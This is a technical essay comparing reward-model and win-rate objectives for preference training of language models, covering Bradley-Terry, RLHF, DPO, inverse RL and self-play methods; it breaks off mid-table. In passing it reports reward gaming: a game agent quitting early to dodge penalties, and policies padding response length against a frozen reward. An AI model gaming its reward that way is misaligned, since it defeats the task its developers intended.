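# Win-rate objectives and reward-model objectives for aligning language models with human preferences

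## Preference data, reward models and win rates

Developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, after which it can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. Later stages turn it into an assistant. Some use demonstrations for the model to imitate, and others use problems whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic or code that has to pass a test. Preference training covers much of the rest, including judgments about which of two explanations is clearer, which poem is better, or which refusal is less irritating. Nobody knows how to write a program that makes these judgments, but people can usually compare two responses and pick the one they prefer.

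Suppose a developer has collected a hundred thousand choices of the form "for this prompt, A is better than B". A training algorithm needs a number to increase. The developer can work out scores for responses that best explain the choices, then train the model to write high-scoring responses. Alternatively, the developer can skip the scores and increase the probability that the model's response beats a response from some opponent. The two methods are nearly equivalent under a certain assumption about how people choose, but people's choices may not satisfy it.

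*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the use of comparisons to 2011, when two groups independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect a reward that someone has to specify. Specifying one is hard for, say, a household robot, and designers who try often end up with a system that collects the reward without doing the task. One game-playing agent learned to quit early to avoid negative points. Demonstrations can replace a written reward only where someone can give good ones, and a system that learns from them struggles to outperform its teacher. Comparing two attempts is much easier for a person than specifying a reward or demonstrating the task well.

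### What a preference dataset contains

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the answers of several language models. A user asks, "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. The two answers differ in accuracy, length and caution, and the preference label does not record which of these differences mattered.

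In this setting, a language model is called a *policy*, written π, and it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, break a preference dataset into a distribution of prompts, two policies that each supply one response, and a labeller, which they treat as a probability of choosing one response over the other. The developer picks the prompts and the two policies, while the labeller's probabilities depend on who does the labelling. In open datasets, the two policies are often the same model sampled twice.

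The way a developer asks labellers to compare responses has some influence on the preferences they record. Lambert compares several interfaces in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject. Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so labellers always had to favour one response, while the public comparison site Arena lets visitors declare a tie. Most developers then keep only which response won and discard the strength of the preference. For Llama 2, Meta tried to use that strength by training the reward model to score the two responses further apart when the labeller's preference was stronger. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Meta dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

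### From choices to scores

The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response to a prompt a single score r(y) and assumes that

P(y beats y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any gap in score into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

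The developer fits the model by finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. If A beat B in 60 of 100 comparisons and there were no other data, the best-fitting gap between their scores would be log(60/40), about 0.41. Liu and colleagues note that if the score is a linear function of fixed features of the text, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The predictions depend only on gaps between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes no predicted choice. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and scores for different prompts need not be comparable.

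The Bradley–Terry assumption is strong because it determines how often A beats C from how often A beats B and B beats C, without any data comparing A with C. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply (1.5 × 2.33 ≈ 3.5), so A must beat C with probability 3.5/4.5, or about 0.778, as Zhang and Ranganath point out.

Now suppose people compare A with C, and A wins only 65 per cent of the time. The majorities still rank A above B above C, so they do not form a circle (a Condorcet cycle), which no set of scores could reproduce either. Even so, no three Bradley–Terry scores match all three percentages. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best fit predicts about 0.55 for A over B, 0.65 for B over C and 0.70 for A over C, while the true values are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.65. It gets the order right but every probability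 wrong by about five points. If the developer had never collected the comparison of A with C, the model would have fitted the data perfectly but overestimated A's win rate against C by 13 points. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formulas a useful approximation that often works well in practice, which seems a fair description given these errors.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard pipeline built on these scores. OpenAI established the pipeline's standard form in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Lambert gives the sizes of InstructGPT's three steps.

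1. Human-written demonstrations, about ten thousand of them, teach the model to answer in the format of question and response. The result usually serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref.
2. Labellers compare responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the developer fits a *reward model* to their choices. This is a language model whose final layer now produces one number, the score, in place of a prediction of the next word.
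3. On some 31,000 prompts the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable.

In the second step, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields up to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are strongly correlated, and the reward model overfitted when the developers shuffled them into the data. The developers therefore averaged the loss within each prompt.

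The third step does not maximise the score alone. It maximises

E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π moves away from π_ref. The coefficient τ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

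The first reason matters because reward models make many mistakes. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) reported that they were typically at most 60 to 75 per cent accurate on comparisons held out from their training. Some of that shortfall comes from disagreement between people. Where people split 60 to 40 on a pair, even a perfect model of their preferences gets the individual label wrong 40 per cent of the time. But held-out accuracy doesn't separate this disagreement from real mistakes, and the policy will train against both.

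Post-training in 2026 has many more stages than InstructGPT's three, and RLHF is one of them. This stage may use human feedback only indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, includes an RLHF stage that takes its prompts from a well-known human preference dataset but ignores the human labels. A published reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores every response, with an added length penalty. The stage excludes instruction-following prompts because the reward model could not reliably assess whether a response met a complicated set of constraints.

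### The best policy under a KL penalty

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Take one prompt at a time and leave x out of the notation. Dividing the objective by −τ turns the task into minimising

E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/τ], with y drawn from π.

Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) over all responses.

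Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting π_opt into the expression above gives KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z. The term log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two policies are identical. So the best policy is π_opt, or in short

π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/τ).

Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another by e^(1/τ). This factor is 2.7 when τ = 1 and about 22,000 when τ = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

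Because the formula always includes the reference policy, the optimal policy can still favour a worse response, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. Suppose the reference policy writes a worse response twenty times as often as a better one, with a reward gap of 1 between them. At τ = 1, the optimal policy still writes the worse response more than seven times as often. The optimisation has worked as intended, because the developer chose to penalise movement away from the reference policy, and moving further would increase the penalty by more than the reward.

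### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, DPO, comes from reading the same formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

r(y) = τ log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ log Z.

Computing Z would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same for both, so it cancels:

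P(y beats y') = σ(τ log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ log(π_opt(y')/π_ref(y'))).

The right-hand side contains no reward at all. A developer can therefore put the trainable policy π in the place of π_opt and fit it to the choices directly, by minimising the average of

−log σ(τ log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − τ log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))).

This is the reward model's loss with τ log(π/π_ref) in place of the score. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and the effect is larger when the implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order. The loss still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, but there is no separate reward model to fit, and the policy doesn't need to generate text during training.

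Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and RLHF share an objective only when the reference policy does not favour the less preferred responses too strongly. This seems too strong as a claim about the two methods' optimal policies. Z cancels algebraically whichever response the optimal policy favours, so if preferences follow Bradley–Terry and the data cover every pair well enough, DPO's best policy is the RLHF optimum, however strongly the reference policy favours the less preferred responses. Their warning about training is harder to dismiss. The DPO loss can fall while the policy still gives the rejected response more probability than the chosen one, and a developer who watches only the loss will not notice.

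DPO is still used for fairly complex tasks. *Thomson* (2026) is a recipe for training models to carry out long research assignments. It cuts recorded assignments at decisive points, such as the choice between calling a search tool and answering immediately, and pairs a chosen continuation with a rejected one at each point.

### Win rates, preference models and judges

The other candidate for the number to push up is the *win rate*, the probability that a response from one policy is preferred to a response from another:

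P(π beats π') = E[P(y beats y')], with y drawn from π and y' from π', averaged over prompts.

The second policy is the *opponent*. Any policy has a win rate of 0.5 against itself. The definition uses a probability for each pair of responses rather than scores, so it applies whether or not Bradley–Terry holds.

A reward model can supply that probability by scoring each response separately and applying σ to the difference between the two scores. A *preference model* instead takes both responses together and returns the probability that the first wins. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains one by supervised learning on the labellers' choices. Because a preference model doesn't have to give each response its own score, it can represent the preferences in the earlier example (0.60, 0.70 and 0.65), which a reward model cannot. Every reward model therefore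 defines a preference model, but some preference models don't correspond to any reward model.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes both a reward model and a preference model. The reward model is a small Gemma model that outputs a single number. The preference model is based on the larger LLaMA3-8B, trained on about 700,000 labelled pairs, and replaces the human labellers in simulated experiments. Usage varies between authors, and Lambert sometimes writes "preference model" for a model that scores one response, so it is worth checking how many responses a model takes as input.

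A *judge* is a general-purpose language model that is given a prompt and two responses and asked which response is better. It needs no training on preference data, and most published win rates now come from judges. Judges are sensitive to the wording of the instruction. Rafailov and colleagues used two versions to compare summaries. One asked which summary better covers the important points, and the other also asked for concision. They shuffled the order of the summaries for each comparison.

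A win rate depends on who judges and how ties are counted. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a policy before and after reinforcement learning, using four language-model judges and a small group of non-expert people. Individually, the judges gave the trained policy 56.7 to 62.0 per cent wins. By majority vote, the judges gave it 63.3 per cent wins and 13.3 per cent losses, and the people gave it 50.7 per cent wins and 8.7 per cent losses. Most of the difference lies in ties, which made up 23 per cent of the judges' verdicts and about 41 per cent of the people's. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 75 per cent for the judges and 71 per cent for the people. If ties are left out, it is 83 per cent for the judges and 85 per cent for the people. None of these conventions is wrong, but a reader who sees only "win rate" cannot tell which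 one was used.

### Three responses and three targets

In a small example, a prompt has three possible responses, y₀, y₁ and y₂, with rewards 0, 1 and 2. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reference policy picks each response a third of the time, and τ = 1. The weights exp(r/τ) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and dividing each by their sum gives the optimal policy.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimal policy | Win rate of this response over the reference policy |
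|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| y₁ | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| y₂ | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The last column averages over the three responses the reference policy might write. For example, the value for y₂ is the mean of 0.88 against y₀, 0.73 against y₁ and 0.5 against itself. Weighting the column by the optimal policy's probabilities gives that policy's win rate over the reference, 0.09 × 0.30 + 0.24 × 0.50 + 0.67 × 0.70 ≈ 0.62. The optimal policy's average reward is about 1.58, compared with 1 for the reference.

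Always answering y₂ would give a higher reward, 2, and a higher win rate, 0.70. But its KL penalty would be log 3, about 1.10, so it would score 0.90 on the penalised objective, below both the reference policy's 1.00 and the optimal policy's 1.31. Halving τ to 0.5 changes the optimal policy's probabilities to about 0.02, 0.12 and 0.87 and raises its win rate to 0.67.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, reward and win rate rise together but measure different things. The reward gap r(y) − r(y') is the logarithm of the odds that y beats y'. As Zhang and Ranganath observe, maximising average reward therefore maximises the average log-odds of winning. A win-rate objective instead maximises the average probability of winning. Raising the probability of beating a given response from 98 to 99.8 per cent adds 2.3 to the log-odds but only 1.8 percentage points to the win rate against that response.

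With no KL penalty and preferences this orderly, the distinction does not change the answer. The response y₂ has the highest reward, it has the best win rate over the reference policy, and neither of the other responses beats it. Each of these reasons for choosing y₂ corresponds to a different aim for preference training. The first is to treat the comparisons as evidence of how good each response is, fit a reward to them and maximise it, as RLHF and DPO do. The second is to treat winning itself as the goal and maximise the win rate against an opponent chosen in advance, most naturally the reference policy. The third, which Munos and colleagues pursue, is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

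## The case for inferring a scalar reward

When someone picks the shorter of two summaries, the choice is only weak evidence that she values brevity, because she may have skimmed the longer one or clicked the wrong button. Supporters of a scalar reward treat every comparison as this kind of evidence. They first infer what people value and then train a model to pursue it. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) concede in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that human behaviour is often inconsistent and badly expressed, but they count it among the most informative guides to people's goals.

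Separating values from choices lets a developer correct for mistakes. Suppose labellers tend to pick longer responses because length looks like effort. The developer can fit

P(y beats y') = σ(r(y) − r(y') + c · (length of y − length of y')),

then drop the length term and maximise r alone. A plain win rate counts the mistaken choices along with the rest. But the comparisons cannot establish that the taste for length was a mistake. Labellers who really want detail would produce the same data, and a flexible enough r would absorb the length term anyway. The developer has to supply that judgment.

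### From behaviour to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a lot of a given reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 and had to deal with the fact that many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, since no alternative would have earned more.

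Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, removes much of this ambiguity by assuming that people choose noisily, with the probability of each option growing exponentially with its reward. For text, the probability that a person writes y is exp(r(y)) divided by the sum of exp(r(y')) over every response y' the person could have written. Under this model, if the reward were zero for every response, people would write gibberish as often as sense, which any set of demonstrations contradicts.

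Now let the person choose between only two responses. The sum has two terms, and

exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y'))) = σ(r(y) − r(y')),

which is the Bradley–Terry model. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use this link between the two models. A demonstration is a choice from a menu of all possible responses, and a comparison is a choice from a menu of two. In both cases the developer looks for the reward that makes the observed choices most probable, so reward modelling is inverse reinforcement learning with a short menu. The short menu is also much easier to compute with, because nobody can sum over every possible response.

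### What the choices leave open

Some features of the reward cannot be determined from preference data, however much the developer collects. One is the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which cancels when two responses to that prompt are compared. This is harmless because the constant also cancels in the optimal policy.

The scale of the reward is a bigger problem. People may choose more or less consistently, which a parameter β for the sharpness of their choices can express:

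P(y beats y') = σ(β · (r(y) − r(y'))).

The data determine only the product of β and the reward gap. A gap of 1 with β = 2 and a gap of 2 with β = 1 both imply that the better response wins 88 per cent of the time. Reward modelling sets β to 1 by convention, and so measures reward in units of choice noise. If β is the same everywhere, the developer can make up for the unknown scale by adjusting the KL coefficient τ, since doubling both the rewards and τ leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

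But β probably varies across questions. Suppose labellers judge cooking questions twice as consistently as medical ones, while a good answer is equally valuable in both. The fitted reward gaps will be half as large for medical questions. With a single τ, the policy then improves less on medical questions, only because labellers find them harder to judge.

### A game between a reward and a policy

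Fitting a reward to demonstrations requires knowing what a policy that is optimal for that reward would write. With a KL penalty, this policy is π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/τ), and the highest value of the penalised objective is τ log Z. Substituting these into the probability of the demonstrations turns the inference into a game:

maximise over r, and minimise over π, the quantity E[r(human response)] − E[r(response from π)] + τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

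One player chooses a reward that scores human responses above the policy's responses. The other chooses a policy that closes the gap without moving too far from the reference policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as length and number of examples, the game ends when each feature has the same average in the policy's responses as in the human ones.

A common variant replaces the reward player with a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability D(y) that y came from the demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar explain that the reward is then log D(y) − log(1 − D(y)). They also note that the same demonstrations can lead to different rewards, depending on how the gap between policy and demonstrator is measured.

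Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, plays this game without a separate reward model. In each round, the current model answers the prompts in a demonstration dataset. The developer then trains the next model with the DPO loss, using the human response as chosen, the current model's response as rejected, and the current model as the reference policy. The process converges when the model's responses have the same distribution as the demonstrations.

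The name "self-play" is a little misleading. The model does train against an earlier copy of itself, but the human response is always treated as the better one, so no one judges the responses. In a game between two policies, by contrast, a preference model or a person judges each pair of responses. That game needs no demonstrations, and its equilibrium policy can produce better responses than any demonstrator wrote.

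Swamy and colleagues prove that a simplified SPIN, with a linear loss and rejected responses sampled from the model being trained, has the same expected update as supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the demonstrations. Because the model's probabilities always sum to one, lowering the probability of its own samples has no effect on average. Any advantage of the actual SPIN must therefore come from its nonlinear loss or from sampling rejected responses from an earlier version of the model.

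SPIN also loses its training signal as the two kinds of response become alike. *IRIS* (Liao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares SPIN with three successors and the paper's own method, all starting from the same seven-billion-parameter model. Each method used 50,000 demonstrations for five rounds, while supervised fine-tuning used 200,000. Each score is an average over ten standard tests.

| Method | Change from SPIN | Best average score | Round |
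|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 41.99 | – |
| SPIN | – | 41.17 | 3 |
| SPACE | Separate losses for human and model responses | 42.40 | 5 |
| SPIF | A penalty that keeps the implied reward from growing without limit | 42.40 | 3 |
| T-SPIN | Adds responses from earlier rounds | 43.56 | 5 |
| IRIS | Adjusts how strongly the loss weights extreme samples | 44.57 | 5 |

SPIN did not beat supervised fine-tuning in Liao and colleagues' results, although they write that every self-play method did. Much of the lead of its successors, T-SPIN and IRIS, comes from one test of instruction following, on which each gained almost 11 points over supervised fine-tuning. That gain accounts for about two-thirds of T-SPIN's overall margin and two-fifths of IRIS's.

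They also found that SPIN lowered the implied reward of the human responses during training. The reward of the model's own responses fell faster, so the gap between the two still widened. SPIN's loss allows this because it depends only on that gap.

### Learning rewards from demonstrations

Other recent work keeps the reward and the policy separate. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training a policy against the current reward model and refitting the reward model. The refitting step uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with each demonstration treated as the winner over a fresh response from the policy.

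In a summarisation experiment, a model with one billion parameters learned from 10,000 summaries written by a model almost seven times larger. Its win rate against the larger model rose from 24 to 33 per cent, as judged by a GPT-4 model. The paper's subtitle describes alignment "without explicit human preferences", but the larger model had been trained with RLHF, so human preferences had already shaped its summaries.

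The second experiment trained a seven-billion-parameter model on dialogues. Two rounds raised its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point conversation test, from 5.37 to 6.60. SPIN reached 6.16 after one round but fell to 3.29 after the second. The learned reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response in a public benchmark rose from 56 to 70 per cent, but its accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62 to 49 per cent, which is about chance. The reward model apparently learned little from the dialogues about which requests to refuse.

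*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses a much simpler reward that a developer can inspect. The reward depends on eight features of a response, including its length, its topics and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. A logistic classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses using these features, their squares and their products. GPT-5.1, rather than humans, wrote the demonstrations, half for adults and half for children.

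With 4,000 demonstrations, supervised fine-tuning gave a three-billion-parameter Qwen model a win rate of 79.0 per cent against its original version, excluding ties. Further training with the inferred reward raised this to 85.8 per cent and DPO raised it to 82.0 per cent, while directly maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings lowered it to 73.8 per cent. This supports the idea that demonstrations reveal how people, or in this case GPT-5.1, trade off different qualities. The result did not hold for a Gemma model, where directly maximising the ratings gave 75.9 per cent and the inferred reward gave 61.8 per cent.

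Wiliński and colleagues also tested fitting the reward once and then freezing it, as standard RLHF does within a training run. The average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and the win rate was only 58.1 per cent. By the end, the classifier rated a response from the policy as more expert-like than a demonstration about 92 per cent of the time. Refitting the reward to the policy's latest responses kept the average near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8 per cent win rate. A developer who can read the reward can sometimes repair it by hand instead. Removing length from the features gave a win rate of 83.7 per cent, even with a frozen reward.

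A developer may be able to get these benefits without learning a reward. *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) matches the statistics of a model's samples to those of the demonstrations in a feature space. This method was as accurate as reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but it didn't use a checker. So a developer with good demonstrations has less need for an explicit reward than one with only comparisons.

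### One score per response

Using scores takes little computation. A reward model ranks 500 candidate responses with 500 evaluations, while comparing every pair would take 124,750. The saving is often smaller. If preferences are transitive, a knockout tournament finds the best of 500 in 499 comparisons, and training against an opponent can use a single comparison per response.

A developer can also use the same scores to train one policy, to filter data for another, or to pick the best of many sampled responses to a user's question (best-of-N sampling). Developers can reuse a preference model too, but they have to choose an opponent before it can score a single response.

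The main attraction of inferring a scalar reward is that a reward model can score responses that nobody has compared. It needs to do this because comparisons are sparse. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that about 130 language models on a public comparison site shared 1.7 million comparisons, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 on average. That is enough to estimate a separate score for every model. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. Estimating N unrelated scores would take at least on the order of N log N comparisons. A reward model instead computes its scores from an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text, so similar texts get similar scores.

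Sun and colleagues prove that this works in principle. As the number of comparisons n grows, a neural network on top of the embedding recovers the true preference probabilities. Ignoring logarithmic factors, its error shrinks at least as fast as

n^(−(1+a)s / ((1+a)s + d)),

where d is the number of dimensions of the embedding, s is the smoothness of the preference probabilities and a is a second regularity constant. The guarantee is very weak for realistic embeddings. With a = 1, s = 2 and d = 2,000, the exponent is about −0.002, so a thousand times more data would lower the bound by 1.4 per cent. Practical reward models must rely on some simpler structure that the theorem does not assume.

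A second bound concerns the reward gaps and contains a factor of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is roughly the probability that the first response wins. This factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and about 100 when one response wins 99 per cent of the time. Reward models are therefore least reliable when estimating how much better a very good response is than a very bad one.

Perhaps a developer doesn't need accurate gaps between rewards. Sun and colleagues propose a weaker requirement, *order consistency*, which means that the truly better of two responses should get the higher score. A reward model can satisfy this while getting every probability wrong, and a developer can still use it to pick the best of 500 candidates. Distorting the rewards without changing their order doesn't affect the results of best-of-N sampling. It does affect RLHF with a KL penalty, which depends on the gaps, contrary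 to Sun and colleagues' claim that it won't affect the results of optimisation. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and τ = 1, the optimal policy gave the best response a probability of 0.67. Squaring the rewards keeps their order but raises this probability to 0.94.

If only the order of responses matters, simpler methods can produce a score. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict from a single response whether it won its comparison, then used the predicted log-odds as the score. They compared these classifiers with Bradley–Terry reward models in more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models, two datasets and different amounts and qualities of labels. They measured how much each reward model improved responses through best-of-500 sampling. The classifiers generally did better, and noisy labels hurt them less. Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than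 10 per cent of the labels were wrong.

A published reward model supplied the labels in these runs, with logistic noise added. Every simulated labeller therefore had a single score for each response and chose exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so the runs cannot show whether people do. Even though the labels fit its assumptions, the Bradley–Terry loss often did worse than the classifier, which estimates how often a response beats the alternatives in the dataset. That estimate is a win rate, known in voting theory as a Borda score.

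Sun and colleagues also had the simulated labeller compare responses to different prompts. This improved the reward models substantially, mostly where two responses to the same prompt were too similar for comparing them to be informative. Comparisons across prompts would also determine the otherwise arbitrary constant for each prompt. A simulated labeller can easily compare a recipe with an answer about tax law, but it is less clear what a person would mean by preferring one to the other.

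### Why the detour through a reward can help

Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industrial and open-source comparisons in which two-stage RLHF with fresh samples did better than fitting the policy directly, as DPO does. These results are surprising because a reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it, and sampling from a policy adds none, so direct fitting should work at least as well.

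They first prove that RLHF and DPO return the same policy, however few comparisons there are, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same set of rewards and the optimisation is perfect. To find out why the methods differ in practice, they then run controlled summarisation experiments with the same optimiser for both. The results are evidence against three ideas as a full explanation: that RLHF stays closer to the reference policy, that fresh samples help the computation, and that reward models can learn from more varied data.

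*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* favours the explanation that judging is often simpler than producing. Checking a completed sudoku, for example, is easier than completing one. Similarly, a short rule might be enough to rank summaries, while a policy has to produce a summary that satisfies the rule for every text. If a developer fits the policy directly, the comparisons have to single it out from a huge set of policies, many of which fit the data by accident. If the developer fits a reward first, the comparisons only have to single out a fairly simple rule, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that is optimal for it. Swamy's 2026 version of the paper adds that the smaller search requires less data.

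This is a good argument for learning a model to judge responses before training a policy, but that model need not produce a scalar reward. Reinforcement learning can also use a preference model's comparisons between responses. Swamy and colleagues themselves say that the Bradley–Terry assumption is unreasonable for comparisons pooled from many people, though they adopt it for most of their analysis.

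### Whether the score depends on what people compared

A reward that measures what people value should not depend on which pairs of responses the developer showed them. Given enough data, the fitted reward meets this requirement if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. But Munos and colleagues prove that whenever preferences depart from that model, the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that generated the responses.

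The effect can be large enough to reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, where A beats B 60 per cent of the time, the best-fitting scores ranked A above B when every pair was equally common. Now suppose that preferences stay the same, but the policy writes C 80 per cent of the time and A and B 10 per cent each. Most of the informative comparisons involve C, and B beats C more often than A does (70 per cent of the time, compared with 65). The best-fitting scores now rank B above A and predict that A beats B only 48 per cent of the time.

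Munos and colleagues also prove that the fitted model exactly predicts each response's average win rate against the policy that supplied the data. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the reward ranks responses by how often they beat that policy. B now ranks above A because it wins more often against a policy that mostly writes C. The developer set out to measure what people value but has instead measured how often responses beat one particular policy.

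Supporters of a scalar reward can reply that developers should refit the reward as the policy changes, which helped in the experiments of Wiliński and colleagues. Munos and colleagues see this as a drawback, since each round of training requires a new reward, while a developer can keep a preference model and add to its data. They accept that a preference model also depends on its data when the data are limited. If it has mostly been trained on comparisons with C, it will predict poorly between A and B. But collecting more data from the same policy will eventually correct the preference model, while the reward model will predict with increasing confidence that B beats A.

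## The case for making win rate the objective

A developer who fits a reward to preferences that depart from Bradley–Terry ends up ranking responses by how often they beat one particular policy. Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the right thing to measure, because comparisons contain information only about which responses win. They think a developer should choose the opponent explicitly and maximise the win rate against it.

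### Two requirements and a theorem

Zhang and Ranganath start by asking how to grade a policy using preference data alone. The grade may depend on the policy, the opponent, the distribution of prompts and the labellers' preference probabilities. They impose two requirements on it.

The first, *preference-consistency*, covers the simplest case, in which there is a single prompt, the policy always writes y, and the opponent always writes y'. The grade must then equal h(P(y beats y')) for some strictly increasing function h, so a policy whose response wins more often gets a higher grade.

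The second, *prevalence-consistency*, covers mixtures. If a policy acts like policy A 70 per cent of the time and like policy B 30 per cent of the time, its grade must be 0.7 times A's grade plus 0.3 times B's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that a grade meets both requirements exactly when it has the form

E[h(P(y beats y'))], with y drawn from π and y' from the opponent, averaged over prompts.

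The proof uses the fact that any policy is a mixture of policies that each write one fixed response. By the second requirement, the policy's grade is therefore a weighted average of their grades. Splitting up the opponent and the prompts in the same way reduces the grade to an average over cases with one prompt and two fixed responses. The first requirement then gives the value of each case. Zhang and Ranganath call the result an *h-win rate*. If h leaves the probability unchanged, the h-win rate is the ordinary win rate.

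The theorem excludes some popular measures, such as how often a policy assigns more probability to the preferred response in a stored pair. This measure breaks the second requirement because the policy may almost never write either response.

### How much the requirements assume

Under preference-consistency, only the probability of winning matters when comparing two responses. A developer who corrects for labellers' taste for long answers will reject this, because she sometimes wants to give a higher grade to the response that wins less often. The theorem doesn't show that she is wrong, since her correction rests on a judgment that didn't come from the comparisons. The proof supports only the claim that win rate is what remains if a developer assumes nothing else, which is narrower than the paper's subtitle, "Everything should be understood through win rate".

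The requirement also applies the same h to every prompt, so a 90 per cent preference between two jokes counts as much as one between two answers about a drug dose. A developer can give the medical prompts more weight, but she can't determine from the comparisons how much more.

Prevalence-consistency is the more restrictive requirement. It rules out rewarding variety, so a policy that alternates between two equally popular poems gets the same grade as one that always writes the first. It also excludes many ways of avoiding risk. Suppose one policy wins 60 per cent of the time on every topic, while another wins 70 per cent on five topics out of six and 10 per cent on the sixth. Their ordinary win rates are equal, but setting h to the logarithm would favour the steadier policy, because the logarithm penalises responses that almost always lose. However, no choice of h can express a rule such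 as "win at least half the time on every topic", because that rule depends on the worst topic and the grade has to be an average.

The KL penalty breaks this requirement too, because a mixture of two different policies has a KL divergence below the average of their two divergences. Zhang and Ranganath treat the penalty as protection against errors in the estimated preferences, so they don't count it as part of what makes a policy good. This seems reasonable, but it means the objective that developers optimise is not one of those the theorem identifies.

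The theorem also leaves the choice of opponent open. In the earlier example, A beats both B and C more than half the time. But if the opponent always writes C, the win-rate objective selects B, because B beats C 70 per cent of the time and A beats C 65 per cent of the time. Most theoretical work uses the reference policy as the opponent, while public leaderboards often use a strong published model. A developer can also let the opponent change during training, which turns the problem into a game between policies.

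### The choice of h

RLHF under Bradley–Terry maximises the average log-odds of winning, which is also an h-win rate, with h(P) = log(P/(1 − P)), the logit. So part of the dispute between reward and win-rate objectives is about which h to use.

The table shows how much an improvement in the probability of winning is worth under three choices of h. In each row, an improvement from 50 to 60 per cent has a value of 1.

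| h | 1 to 10 per cent | 50 to 60 per cent | 90 to 99 per cent |
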